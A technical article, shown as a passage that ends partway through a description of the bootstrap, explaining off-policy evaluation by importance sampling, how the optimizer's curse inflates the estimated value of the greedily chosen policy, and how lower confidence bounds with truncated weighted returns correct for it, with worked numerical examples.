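# The optimizer's curse when choosing a policy from logged data, and its correction by lower confidence bounds

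## Estimating a policy's value from another policy's data

The optimizer's curse is that the option with the highest estimate tends to be worth less than its estimate, even when every estimate is right on average. It matters in machine learning when someone uses records of one decision system's behavior to try to pick a better system. A common correction is to compare the alternatives by lower confidence bounds, which are deliberately pessimistic figures, instead of by their estimates. The severity of the curse and how much the correction can help both depend on how noisy the estimates are, and estimates from another system's records can be very noisy.

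### Policies, returns and values

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, use the home page of a streaming service as their example. The situation is a particular user opening the page at a particular time, the action is the playlist or podcast that appears in the main slot, and the reward is 1 if the user plays it and 0 if not. The value of a policy is the average reward it would earn over everyone who turns up. If situation x arises with probability p(x), the policy π takes action a with probability π(a|x), and r(x, a) is the average reward for that action in that situation, then

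V(π) = Σₓ p(x) Σₐ π(a|x) r(x, a).

Nobody knows r, so nobody can compute V(π) exactly. One can only estimate it.

Many decisions come in sequences. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) studies policies that choose a dose of fluid and a dose of a blood-pressure drug every four hours. Each dose changes the patient's condition, which the next dose has to suit. A trajectory is the record of one such sequence. Its return is the total reward along it, often with later rewards discounted, and the value of a policy is its expected return. A one-step decision is a trajectory of length one.

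The behaviour policy is the policy that was running when the data were collected. A candidate policy is a proposed replacement for the current one. The obvious way to learn a candidate's value is to run it on a random share of users or patients and average the returns. An off-policy estimate instead uses the behaviour policy's records. Douglas and colleagues name medicine, digital advertising and recommendation as fields where this is especially important, because live experiments there can be costly or unethical and can leave participants worse off. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026) describes platforms that pick one item from a catalogue of thousands or millions. A team that keeps revising such a system will have far more candidates than it could test on users, but it can score each one with a single pass through an old log.

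The log records a reward only for the action that the behaviour policy took, so it doesn't show what the user would have done if a different podcast had been on the screen.

### Reweighting the records

Importance sampling gets around this by counting some records more than others. Write b for the behaviour policy, and let record i consist of a situation xᵢ, an action aᵢ and a reward rᵢ. The importance weight of the record is the probability of its action under the candidate divided by the probability under the behaviour policy, wᵢ = π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / b(aᵢ|xᵢ), and the estimate is the weighted average

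V̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ.

If the candidate would take an action twice as often as the behaviour policy did, the log has half as many records of that action as the candidate would have produced, so each one counts double. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true value on average over all the logs that could have arisen. In any situation x the average of w times r is

Σₐ b(a|x) · [π(a|x) / b(a|x)] · r(x, a)

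= Σₐ π(a|x) r(x, a),

because b cancels, and averaging over situations gives V(π). Agarwal and Kakade (2019), in *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning*, a set of lecture notes, trace the idea back to survey statistics in 1952.

The same weighting works for sequences of decisions. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's probabilities for what happens next. The environment's probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel when the trajectory's probability under π is divided by its probability under b, leaving the product of the per-step ratios π/b. An analyst can therefore weight a patient's entire course of treatment without a model of how patients respond. Thomas (2015), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, gives the full derivation.

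The argument rests on a few conditions, one of which is that the analyst knows b. This is usually easy when software picked the actions. Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021) point out in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* that the behaviour policy is often the one running in the system, and the practitioner can query it. Doctors don't record the probabilities of their actions, so analysts of medical records must estimate them, and any error in the estimates carries over into the weights.

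The behaviour policy must also give some probability to every action the candidate might take, or there will be no data on that action to reweight. Thomas proves that when this condition fails and returns cannot be negative, the estimate is never too high on average but can be too low, because the missing actions count as if they earned zero. Using a different estimator does not fix this in general. Agarwal and Kakade note that if the two policies systematically disagree in some share of situations, a bias proportional to that share is unavoidable.

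An off-policy estimate describes how the candidate policy would have performed while the log was being collected. It forecasts future performance only if the environment, including the users and their tastes, stays the same. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) remarks that companies commonly retrain their advertising policies every day because this assumption becomes less reliable over time.

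A popular variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

V̂(π) = Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ.

This is the self-normalized, or weighted, estimate. The weights average 1 in the long run, so the two versions nearly agree in a large log. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the weighted version stays in that range, while the plain version can exceed 1. The weighted version is also usually much less noisy, but it is biased. Thomas gives the extreme case of a single record, where the weight cancels and the estimate is that record's reward. On average, that reward equals the behaviour policy's value, not the candidate's. The bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n.

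### A log with two actions

Suppose a log has 1,000 records, all from identical situations, with rewards of 0 or 1. The behaviour policy took action A with probability 0.95 and action B with probability 0.05. The true success rates are 0.50 for A and 0.45 for B, but the analyst does not know this. The two candidate policies are "always A" and "always B", so their true values equal these success rates.

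For a candidate that always takes one action, the weighted reward of a record is 1/b when the behaviour policy took that action and it succeeded, and zero otherwise. If the success rate is μ, the first case has probability bμ. The mean square of the weighted reward is therefore bμ/b² = μ/b, and its variance is μ/b − μ². (Douglas and colleagues give the general formula for 0/1 rewards, of which this is the simplest case.) Dividing by n and taking the square root gives the standard error, the typical distance between estimate and truth:

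always A: √((0.50/0.95 − 0.50²) / 1,000) ≈ 0.017

always B: √((0.45/0.05 − 0.45²) / 1,000) ≈ 0.094

Both estimates are unbiased, but the estimate for B is much noisier. The estimate for A will usually fall between 0.48 and 0.52, while the estimate for B could easily be 0.36 or 0.54. Since A's true value is only 0.05 higher than B's, B may well rank first by chance.

Part of B's noise comes from the number of B records, which is itself random. The plain estimate for "always B" is the number of successful B records divided by 50, the expected number of B records. If the log contains 60 B records with 27 successes, the plain estimate is 27/50 = 0.54. The weighted version divides by the actual number of B records and gives 27/60 = 0.45, the success rate in the log. Its standard error for B is about 0.070, which is an improvement, but much of the noise remains. Its bias here is negligible. Even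 for a candidate that tosses a fair coin between A and B, the bias is about 0.0001, compared with a standard error of 0.036. The figures 0.017 and 0.094 are for the plain estimate.

Most of the uncertainty comes from how the log was collected. Had the behaviour policy taken each action half the time, the same 1,000 records would have put B's standard error at 0.026. The effect grows with the number of actions. Douglas and colleagues simulated a catalogue of 10,000 items and a candidate policy that spreads its choices over the best ten. They found that 1,000 records from a behaviour policy concentrating on the ten items that looked best on rough estimates estimated the candidate's value as accurately as 100,000 records from one that chose uniformly.

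### How noise grows with the length of a sequence

In a sequence of decisions, the ratios from each step are multiplied together, so the noise compounds even when the two policies are fairly similar. Suppose there are two actions at each step, the behaviour policy picks each with probability 0.5, and the candidate picks one of them with probability 0.75. At each step the ratio is 1.5 or 0.5 with equal chance, so it averages 1, and its mean square is (2.25 + 0.25)/2 = 1.25. The mean squares also multiply across steps, reaching 1.25²⁰ ≈ 87 after 20 steps and 1.25⁵⁰ ≈ 70,000 after 50. For returns of ordinary size, the variance of the estimate grows at about the same rate.

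The average weight is still 1 after 50 steps, but hardly any trajectory has a weight near 1. A typical logged trajectory takes the candidate's favoured action half the time and has a weight below 0.001, while one that takes it at every step has a weight of about 640 million. Nearly all the logged trajectories therefore contribute almost nothing to the average, which depends on a few trajectories with very large weights that the log very probably does not contain.

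Thomas shows the same pattern on a small grid that an agent crosses in at most 100 steps. The behaviour policy moved at random, and the candidate's true value, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.900. The estimate from 500,000 trajectories matched that value to three decimals, but about 70% of the weighted returns were close to zero, and the largest was 68. An unbiased estimate is only guaranteed to be correct on average, and with only a few trajectories this one would usually be far too low and occasionally extremely high.

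*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) gave the problem its name, the horizon being the number of steps. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the error can grow as fast as 2 to the power of the horizon, and that the weighted estimate may need exponentially many trajectories. One partial remedy is to weight each reward only by the ratios up to its own step, since later actions cannot have affected it. On Thomas's grid, this per-decision weighting reduced the largest value from 68 to 1.6. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) found in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* that it does not always reduce the variance, and they worked out conditions under which it does. When the only reward comes at the end, as with survival after sepsis, it gives the same estimate as weighting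 by the ratios for the whole trajectory.

Other estimators avoid the long product by modelling rewards, or by estimating how often each policy visits each state. They can be far less noisy when the model is good, but any errors in the model carry over into the estimate. In some environments, even the best estimator needs a very large amount of logged data. *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* (Jajoo, 2026) constructs an environment with two corridors that look identical. The candidate always walks straight on, while the behaviour policy sometimes passes through a gate that resets which corridor it is in. Only trajectories with no gates provide information about the candidate's value. The behaviour policy gives every action a probability of at least 1/6 at every step, so coverage looks adequate. However, the best possible estimator needs 43 trajectories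 when there are 4 steps, and 143,982 when there are 24, to get within 1/8 of the candidate's value nine times in ten. Seven trajectories collected by running the candidate itself would be enough at any length.

### Effective sample size

A quick check on all this is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ².

The effective sample size equals n when all the weights are the same and falls towards 1 as a single record dominates. Kuzborskij and colleagues explain it as the number of records from the candidate policy itself that would give an estimate of the same quality. In the two-action log, it is about 950 for "always A" and about 50 for "always B", which matches the number of records of each action. For long logs, it is roughly n divided by the mean squared weight. A thousand of the 20-step trajectories above therefore have an effective sample size of about 12, and at 50 steps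 it takes about 70,000 trajectories to reach an effective sample size of one.

Numbers this small occur in practice. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, examined drug choices for 44,894 stroke patients and found an effective sample size of about 94, or 0.21% of the patients, which ruled out importance sampling for that study. The trajectories had only two steps, so lopsided prescribing can shrink the effective sample size even over a short horizon. In the sepsis work, a language model proposes the doses. Pei and colleagues chose not to train it directly on patients' outcomes, partly because the weights over a whole hospital stay can concentrate on a few trajectories.

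A low effective sample size is good reason to distrust an estimate, but a high one is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because the formula uses only the weights in the log. If the log is missing the rare, very large weights, the remaining ones can be so even that the effective sample size is misleadingly high.

An estimate alone doesn't show how noisy it is. A reported 0.54 for "always A" and a reported 0.54 for "always B" look identical in a ranking, although the first would be more than two standard errors from the truth and the second less than one. A lower confidence bound accounts for this noise. It is computed from the data and exceeds the true value with probability at most δ (delta), the error probability that the user allows. If δ is 0.05 and an analyst computed the bound on many fresh logs, it would exceed the true value in at most about one log in twenty. The bound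 is slightly below the estimate for "always A" and far below it for "always B".

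## Why the policy with the highest estimate disappoints

Greedy selection chooses the candidate policy with the highest point estimate. That estimate tends to be too high, even when every candidate's estimate is unbiased. The errors in an unbiased estimate average to zero over all possible logs, but greedy selection adopts a policy only in the logs where its estimate beats the others. In those logs, its error is more likely to be positive.

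Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They considered a firm that pays for an analysis of several investments and takes the one with the highest estimated value. The expected disappointment is the average amount by which the selected option's estimate exceeds its true value. The winner's curse in auctions has the same structure, since the highest bid tends to come from someone who overestimated the prize. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, apply the auction term to policies and point out that an evaluation method can be unbiased for any single policy and still be biased upward for the one an optimizer picks.

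### The proof

Let candidate i have true value Vᵢ and an unbiased estimate V̂ᵢ. Call the selected candidate s and the truly best candidate t. Since s has the highest estimate, V̂ₛ ≥ V̂ₜ. Since t has the highest value, Vₛ ≤ Vₜ. Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives

V̂ₛ − Vₛ ≥ V̂ₜ − Vₜ.

The right-hand side is the error of one fixed candidate, which averages zero, so the left-hand side averages at least zero. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives essentially this argument. The expected disappointment is strictly positive whenever the selected policy has some chance of being worse than t.

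The proof doesn't require the errors to be normal, independent or equally large. It requires an unbiased estimate only for the best candidate, so switching to a slightly biased estimator, such as the self-normalized one, doesn't remove the curse. The curse would disappear only if the bias lowered estimates by as much as selection raises them.

### How large the disappointment is

Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options, all worth exactly zero, with independent normal estimates whose standard error is 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard errors. The highest estimate is too low only if all three are too low, which has a probability of 1/8. With ten such options, the probability falls to 1/1,024.

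The disappointment grows with the number of candidates, but slowly. For equally good candidates with independent normal errors, it is 0.56 standard errors with two candidates, 1.54 with ten, 2.51 with 100 and 3.24 with 1,000. A short calculation shows why the growth is slow. Let M be the largest of N normal errors, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For any positive number λ,

exp(λ E[M]) ≤ E[exp(λM)] ≤ N exp(λ²/2).

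The first step is Jensen's inequality, and the second replaces the largest term by the sum of all N terms. Taking logarithms gives E[M] ≤ (ln N)/λ + λ/2, and minimizing over λ gives E[M] ≤ √(2 ln N). Even with a million candidates, the winner's expected error is at most 5.3 standard errors. The standard error often matters more than the number of candidates. Going from ten candidates to 1,000 roughly doubles the disappointment, while in the two-action log the standard error of "always B" is more than five times that of "always A".

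Equal options are the worst case in one respect, because even perfect estimates could not tell them apart. Smith and Winkler also considered three options worth −Δ, 0 and +Δ, again with a standard error of 1. As the separation Δ grows, the best option wins more often and the disappointment shrinks. Their original figures made it shrink much too quickly. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, traced the mistake to their simulation and published new figures:

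| Separation Δ | Expected disappointment, as first printed | Expected disappointment, corrected | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The old figures still circulate, for example in Ben-Haim's notes. They match the gap between the highest estimate and the value of the *best* option, but the disappointment is the gap between the highest estimate and the value of the option *selected*. At a separation of 1, the highest estimate averages 1.22 and the best option is worth 1, so the first gap is 0.22. But another option is selected about a quarter of the time, so the selected option is worth only 0.68 on average, and the disappointment is 0.54.

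Positive correlation between the estimates' errors reduces the expected disappointment. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options whose estimates are each too high or too low by a fixed amount, with equal chance. If the errors are independent, the chosen option's estimate is too high 75% of the time, because this happens whenever at least one estimate is too high. If the errors always match, it is too high only half the time and the bias vanishes. For N equally good candidates with normal errors and the same correlation ρ between every pair, the expected disappointment is the figure for independent errors multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With 1,000 candidates and a correlation of 0.9, it is 1.02 standard errors, about the same as for four independent candidates.

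Estimates made from the same log are often correlated. Two policies that agree in most situations put nearly the same weights on the same records, so their estimates share most of their errors. The highest estimate among a thousand small variations on one policy is therefore inflated much less than the highest among a thousand unrelated policies. Policies that always disagree don't have this overlap. "Always A" and "always B" never put weight on the same record, and their estimates have a correlation of about −0.14, because a log with more records of one action has fewer of the other.

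### An overstated gain and a wrong choice

Someone who selects greedily may expect too much from the selected policy, and may also pass over a better one. Gelman's post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) reserves the term for the overstated estimate and stresses that the optimizer is not necessarily making bad decisions. With three equal options, no choice can be wrong, yet the highest estimate is still 0.85 too high on average. At a separation of 1, the highest estimate is on average 0.54 too high, and the selected option is on average 0.32 worse than the best one.

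When the estimates are equally noisy, the main problem is that the selected policy's value is overestimated. Greedy selection still sometimes picks the wrong policy, but if the errors are normal and equally large, and nothing else distinguishes the candidates, the policy with the highest estimate is the best available choice. It makes sense to keep that policy but expect it to perform worse than its estimate.

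When some estimates are noisier than others, choosing the highest can mean choosing a worse option. A comment on the online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. The first box is labeled 50, which is exact. Each of the other nine labels is the number of coins in the box plus the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. Those labels are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. All nine boxes hold 45 coins, but five of their labels are above 50, which is unsurprising given the noise. Someone who chooses the box labeled 60 gets five fewer coins than the first box holds.

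Greedy selection may also choose an action only because the log rarely contains it. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) consider actions that are all worth zero. The estimate for action a has variance 1/N(a), where N(a) is the number of times the log contains a. If nine actions have 100 records each and a tenth has one, the tenth will have the highest estimate about 44% of the time, although it is no better than the rest.

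This tilt towards noisy candidates arises only when there are at least three. If two candidates are equally good and their errors are symmetric, the noisier one wins exactly half the time. Noise in a two-way choice still lets a worse policy win more often, and greatly exaggerates its value when it does.

In the two-action log, "always A" is worth 0.50 and "always B" 0.45, with standard errors of 0.017 and 0.094. The estimated difference, B minus A, averages −0.05. Its standard error, including the small negative correlation, is about 0.098. Under a normal approximation, the probability that it comes out positive is

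P(B ranks first) ≈ Φ(−0.05/0.098) ≈ 0.30,

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Greedy selection therefore picks the worse policy in about 30% of logs. In those logs the estimate for B averages 0.56 and the estimate for A averages 0.49. The analyst sees an advantage of about 0.06 for B, when choosing B over A actually loses 0.05.

In the other 70% of logs, where A wins, its estimate is only about 0.003 too high on average. Nearly all the overestimation comes from the logs in which the analyst wrongly picks B. Over all logs, the winner's estimate averages 0.519 and its true value averages 0.485, so the expected disappointment is 0.034. The wrong choices lower the average value by 0.015 compared with always picking A. If the behaviour policy had taken each action half the time, B would have won in only about 13% of logs, and the disappointment would have been about 0.009.

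### Why a search drifts away from the data

A firm's estimates for different investments may be noisy for many reasons, but the noise in off-policy estimates rises systematically as a candidate policy moves away from the behaviour policy, because the effective sample size falls. The noisiest estimates therefore belong to the policies that differ most from the behaviour policy, and a search for the highest estimate tends to select one of them.

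Adding actions to the running example makes the wrong choice much more likely. Suppose the log has the same number of records, but the behaviour policy takes A half the time and each of ten other actions 5% of the time, and each of the ten is worth 0.45. The estimate for each of the ten has the same standard error as B's, 0.094. The share of logs in which A doesn't have the highest estimate rises from about 30% with one such alternative to more than 90% with ten, and the highest estimate averages about 0.60.

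Greedy selection would be fine if the log contained plenty of data on every action. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a survey of learning from fixed datasets, calls this requirement all-policy coverage. It is hard to meet when there are many actions. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, observe that importance weighting can have very high variance when there are many actions or when users differ in many ways, which are often the settings where people most want decisions based on data. Jin and colleagues add that coverage is even harder to achieve when decisions are made in sequence, because the log would have to cover every action in every state the policy might reach.

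The curse also affects a policy built by choosing the best-looking action separately for each kind of user. Gelman discusses decision trees in which someone makes the best-looking choice in each of several strata, then values the whole tree by averaging the estimated payoffs. Every stratum contributes an overestimate, so the errors do not cancel in the average.

Suppose there are 100 equally common groups of users and two equally good actions for each group, and that each of the 200 estimates has an independent normal error with standard deviation σ. For a policy fixed in advance, the errors of the 100 groups largely cancel, leaving a standard error of 0.1σ. If we instead pick the better-looking action in every group, we overestimate each group's value by 0.56σ on average. These overestimates don't cancel, so the policy as a whole is also overestimated by 0.56σ on average, which is 5.6 times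 the standard error for a fixed policy. This amounts to choosing among 2¹⁰⁰ policies, although it takes only 100 comparisons. Bastani and colleagues warn in their 2025 paper that optimizing policies that depend on many details about each person greatly worsens the curse.

### When the errors are skewed

The figures so far are based on roughly normal errors, so an estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. Over many steps, however, importance-sampling estimates are usually too low and occasionally far too high. With such estimates, greedy selection can pick the worse of two policies most of the time.

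*Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection* (Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill, 2017) calls a selection method unfair if it is more likely to choose a worse policy than the best one. Even direct trials can be unfair. A policy that earns 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing is better on average than one that always earns 0.2, but in a single trial of each it scores lower 70% of the time. Importance sampling makes the unfairness much worse. Doroudi and colleagues prove that for a log of any size there is a problem in which importance sampling is unfair, although direct trials would identify the better policy from a single sample.

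One example is a chain of ten states. Going left returns the agent to the start and earns 1. Going right earns nothing until the agent reaches the last state, where each further step to the right earns 10. The behaviour policy goes left or right at random for 200 steps. One candidate policy goes left 99% of the time and is worth about 200. The other goes right 99% of the time and is worth about 1,700. The two candidates are equally far from the behaviour policy, and their importance weights have the same distribution. Yet with 1,000 logged trajectories, the estimate for the left-going policy was higher about 60% of the time with plain importance sampling, and about 95% of the time with weighted importance sampling.

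The right-going policy earns its large rewards in long runs of steps to the right, which the random behaviour policy seldom produces, while the left-going policy earns its small rewards almost anywhere. Doroudi and colleagues note that a person could identify the better policy by glancing at the data or using a simple model of the chain. Importance sampling cannot use this pattern because it assumes almost nothing about how the environment works. Weighted importance sampling did worse here despite its lower variance, so reducing an estimator's variance does not always make it better at ranking policies.

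Trajectories of different lengths create another distortion. In a second example, the agent is equally likely to start in a chain of 2 steps or one of 80. Action X earns 1 per step in the short chain, and action Y earns 1 per step in the long one. A policy that nearly always takes X is worth about 1.4, and one that nearly always takes Y is worth about 40, but their median importance-sampling estimates were 0.98 and 0.01. Almost every long trajectory in the log has a weight near zero, so the estimates reflect only the short chain. This could matter for educational software or chatbots, where users can leave at any time. Importance sampling can favour a policy that drives users away because it produces short trajectories.

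The same skewed distribution of estimates explains both these results and the drift described above. A search drifts towards distant policies because some of their estimates are too high, while in Doroudi and colleagues' examples good policies lose because their estimates are too low. With few candidates, a search tends to miss good distant policies, but as the list grows it becomes more likely to choose a greatly overrated one. Suppose each distant candidate's estimate is zero in 99% of logs and 100 times its true value in the remaining 1%, which makes it unbiased. A single such candidate, however good, will almost always lose to a well-recorded rival. Among 100 such candidates with independent errors, there is a 63% chance that at least one has an estimate 100 times too high, and that one will probably win.

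Doroudi and colleagues also give a condition under which importance sampling is guaranteed to be fair between two policies. If returns cannot be negative, w₁ and w₂ are the largest possible importance weights, and R₁ and R₂ are the largest possible returns, the condition is

w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ ≤ |V₁ − V₂| √(2n / ln 2).

The guarantee is easier to obtain when both policies are close to the behaviour policy, when their values are far apart, or when the log is long. In the two-action log, the largest weights are about 1.05 and 20, and the condition requires about 61,000 records. This is very conservative, since greedy selection already picks the better policy about 70% of the time with 1,000 records. The problem is more serious over long sequences. With two actions, 50 steps and only one rewarding sequence, a log from a behaviour policy that acts at random would need more than 10¹⁴ trajectories for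 the comparison to be fair.

### The regressional Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law is often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart Taxonomy* (Garrabrant, 2017) divides it into four effects. In the simplest, the regressional effect, someone who selects on a proxy measure selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal as well as for the goal itself. In Garrabrant's example, height helps in basketball, but a random seven-foot person would probably not play as well as the best player, who is shorter.

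Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, write the model as

measure = goal + normally distributed noise.

A policy with a very high estimate V̂(π) probably has a high true value V(π), but its estimate probably also has a large positive error from sampling in the logged data. Its true value will therefore probably be lower than its estimate, even if the sampling error averages zero. This is an instance of the regressional effect, in which an option chosen for its high score on a noisy measure tends to do less well on the goal than the measure suggests. Garrabrant lists the optimizer's curse as an example of this effect.

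If the candidates' true values are also normally distributed, with the same mean for all of them, the size of the effect has a simple formula. On average, the share of a candidate's lead over the mean that is real is

variance of the true values / (variance of the true values + variance of the noise).

Suppose true values have a standard deviation of 0.03 and every estimate has a standard error of 0.03. Then a policy that appears to be 0.06 better than average is probably about 0.03 better, half its apparent lead. Shrinkage corrects for this by moving each estimate halfway to the average. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) notes that in this model the expected true value always rises with the estimate, so selecting harder still helps, though by less than the estimates suggest.

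Garrabrant concludes that when only the regressional effect is present, one should still choose the option with the highest measure. That is sound advice when all candidates have equally noisy estimates. It fails for the boxes of coins and for the two-action log, because the share of a lead that is real differs between candidates. If the true values of A and B both came from the distribution above, about 77% of a lead by "always A" would be real, but only about 9% of a lead by "always B". An estimate for A that is 0.02 above average would then imply a higher expected true value than an estimate for B that is 0.10 above.

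El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome of heavy optimization also depends on how often the discrepancy between measure and goal (here, the noise in the estimate) takes extreme values. If extreme discrepancies are common enough, pushing the measure higher can stop helping the goal or even harm it. Long sequences therefore call for particular care, because a few enormous weights can dominate an estimate.

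*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects to calling this Goodhart's law, because the law concerns statistical relationships that break down under pressure, whereas in the regressional case the relationship between measure and goal continues to hold. The objection is mainly about the name, but because the relationship holds, an analyst who knows how noisy each estimate is can correct for the noise, and can reduce it by collecting more data. Four times as many records from the same behaviour policy would halve the standard errors, although no number of records would remove an error in the reward itself.

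## Computing a lower confidence bound for one policy

To correct for noise, an analyst needs to know how far a policy's true value could plausibly be below its estimate. The simplest case is a single policy that the analyst fixed before looking at the log. With no selection among policies, the optimizer's curse does not arise.

### What a 95% lower bound means

A 95% lower bound (δ = 0.05) exceeds the true value in at most 5% of logs. This guarantee describes the procedure that computes the bound L from a log, not the bound from any single log. For example, suppose the true value is strictly between 0 and 1, and a procedure ignores the data and returns 0 with probability 0.95 and 1 with probability 0.05. This procedure meets the definition, but it is wrong whenever it returns 1. A bound of 0.30 therefore doesn't mean that the value has a 95% probability of being above 0.30, a claim that would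 need a prior distribution over values.

The bound also concerns only the average return. A policy worth at least 0.30 may still serve some users badly, and the next hundred users may do worse than average. The bound relies on the same conditions as the estimate, such as correctly recorded action probabilities and an unchanging environment.

*Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2021) defines a bound as having guaranteed coverage for a class of distributions if its probability of error is no higher than stated for every distribution in the class, at every sample size and confidence level. Coverage alone is easy to achieve, since 0 is always a valid lower bound when returns cannot be negative. It is harder to achieve with a bound that is also close to the true value.

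A lower confidence bound requires some assumption about the data. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) cites a 1956 result of Bahadur and Savage that if we know only that a distribution has a finite mean, a test of the mean with error probability 5% can never detect a real difference more than 5% of the time. This is because a tiny chance of an enormous loss could lower the mean without appearing in the sample. Knowing that the values cannot be negative is enough for a lower bound. Analysts can usually ensure this by subtracting the lowest possible return from each return and dividing by the range, so that every return lies between 0 and 1. Importance weights are never negative, so the weighted returns aren't either.

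### A concentration inequality with truncated returns

Hoeffding's inequality, the classic tool for bounding an average, gives a loose bound when weighted returns can be very large. Its lower bound is the average of n independent values between 0 and b, minus b√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). For "always B" in the two-action log, b is 20, because a successful B record counts twenty times. The subtracted term is 0.77, which makes the bound negative and therefore useless, since the values are never below 0.

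*High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes a much worse case on mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill. With 20 steps, the largest possible weighted return was about 2.5 billion, while the largest in 100,000 logged trajectories was about 316. The paper's solution is to replace Xᵢ, the weighted return of record i, with the truncated value Yᵢ = min(Xᵢ, c), where c is a chosen cut-off.

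Since Yᵢ is never larger than Xᵢ, its mean cannot be larger than the mean of Xᵢ, which is V(π). Any lower bound on the mean of the truncated returns is therefore also a lower bound on the policy's value. Non-negativity matters because it places Yᵢ between 0 and c, so the enormous range b no longer enters the calculation. Applying an inequality by Maurer and Pontil to the truncated returns gives

L = Ȳ − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √(2 ln(2/δ) s² / n),

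where Ȳ is the average of the truncated returns and s² is their sample variance.

The last term is a variance penalty. With δ = 0.05 it equals 2.7 standard errors, compared with 1.64 for a normal approximation. The middle term is a range penalty, which depends only on the cut-off and the number of records, so it remains even if every record has the same return. It is needed because the largest returns may be missing from the log by chance, which would make s² too small. The range penalty shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the variance penalty in proportion to 1/√n, so the range penalty matters most in short logs.

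A high cut-off makes the range penalty large, while a low one discards real returns. Trying many cut-offs and keeping the one with the highest bound would repeat the optimizer's curse on a small scale. The theorem requires a cut-off fixed independently of the records used in the bound, so Thomas and colleagues chose it on one twentieth of the data and computed the bound on the rest. In the mountain car log, the average weighted return was 0.191, the best cut-off was around 100, and the bound was 0.154. Without truncation, the same inequality gave −129,703 and Hoeffding's gave −5,831,000. Anderson's bound, which depends on the largest observed return instead of the largest possible one, gave 0.055.

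### The bound for "always B"

Suppose the estimate for "always B" happens to equal its true value, 0.45. (The nearest possible logs contain 22 or 23 successful B records and give 0.44 or 0.46. The figures here are for the midpoint.) Under a normal approximation the 95% lower bound is

0.45 − 1.645 × 0.094 ≈ 0.30.

For the concentration inequality with a cut-off of 20, ln(2/δ) is 3.69 and s² is about 8.8, so

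range penalty: 7 × 20 × 3.69 / (3 × 999) ≈ 0.172

variance penalty: √(2 × 3.69 × 8.8 / 1,000) ≈ 0.255

and the bound is 0.45 − 0.172 − 0.255 ≈ 0.02. If the analyst used 50 of the records to choose the cut-off, it would fall below 0.01. Truncating further doesn't help, because every weighted return is either 0 or 20. A cut-off of 10 would halve the average and both penalties, and so halve the bound. For "always A", where no weighted return exceeds 1.05, the two penalties are only 0.009 and 0.045.

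We can also solve the formula for δ to find how confident we can be that the value reaches a given level. For a value of at least 0.30, the confidence is 95% under the normal approximation and about 6% under the concentration inequality.

The two lower bounds get closer together with more data. If the estimate stayed at 0.45 with 4,000 records, the concentration inequality would give a lower bound of 0.28 and the normal approximation would give 0.37. With 100,000 records, they would give 0.42 and 0.43.

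Logs of this size exist. Thomas and colleagues also tested the method on a simulator of advertising choices, built from data from a company website with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day. The behaviour policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per user over 20 steps, and the candidate about 0.086. With 2 million trajectories, the lower bound for the candidate was 0.077, just enough to show an improvement. With 5 million, it was 0.0803.

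### Student's t and the bootstrap

In their other 2015 paper, Thomas and colleagues set two alternatives beside the concentration inequality. The simpler is Student's t, which gives

L = X̄ − t s/√n,

where X̄ and s are the average and standard deviation of the untruncated weighted returns, and t is the 95th percentile of Student's distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. With 1,000 records t is almost the same as the normal 1.645, so "always B" again gets 0.30. The method assumes that the average of the weighted returns is normally distributed. That becomes true as n grows, but a common rule of thumb that 30 records are enough does not apply here. Phan and colleagues note that averages of importance-weighted data stay skewed at sample sizes much larger than 30.

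The other alternative is the bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap, or BCa. It estimates the distribution of the average from the log itself:

1. Draw n weighted returns from the log at random, with replacement, and record their average. Repeat this 2,000 times.
2. Sort the 2,000 averages. A plain bootstrap would take the fifth percentile as the bound.
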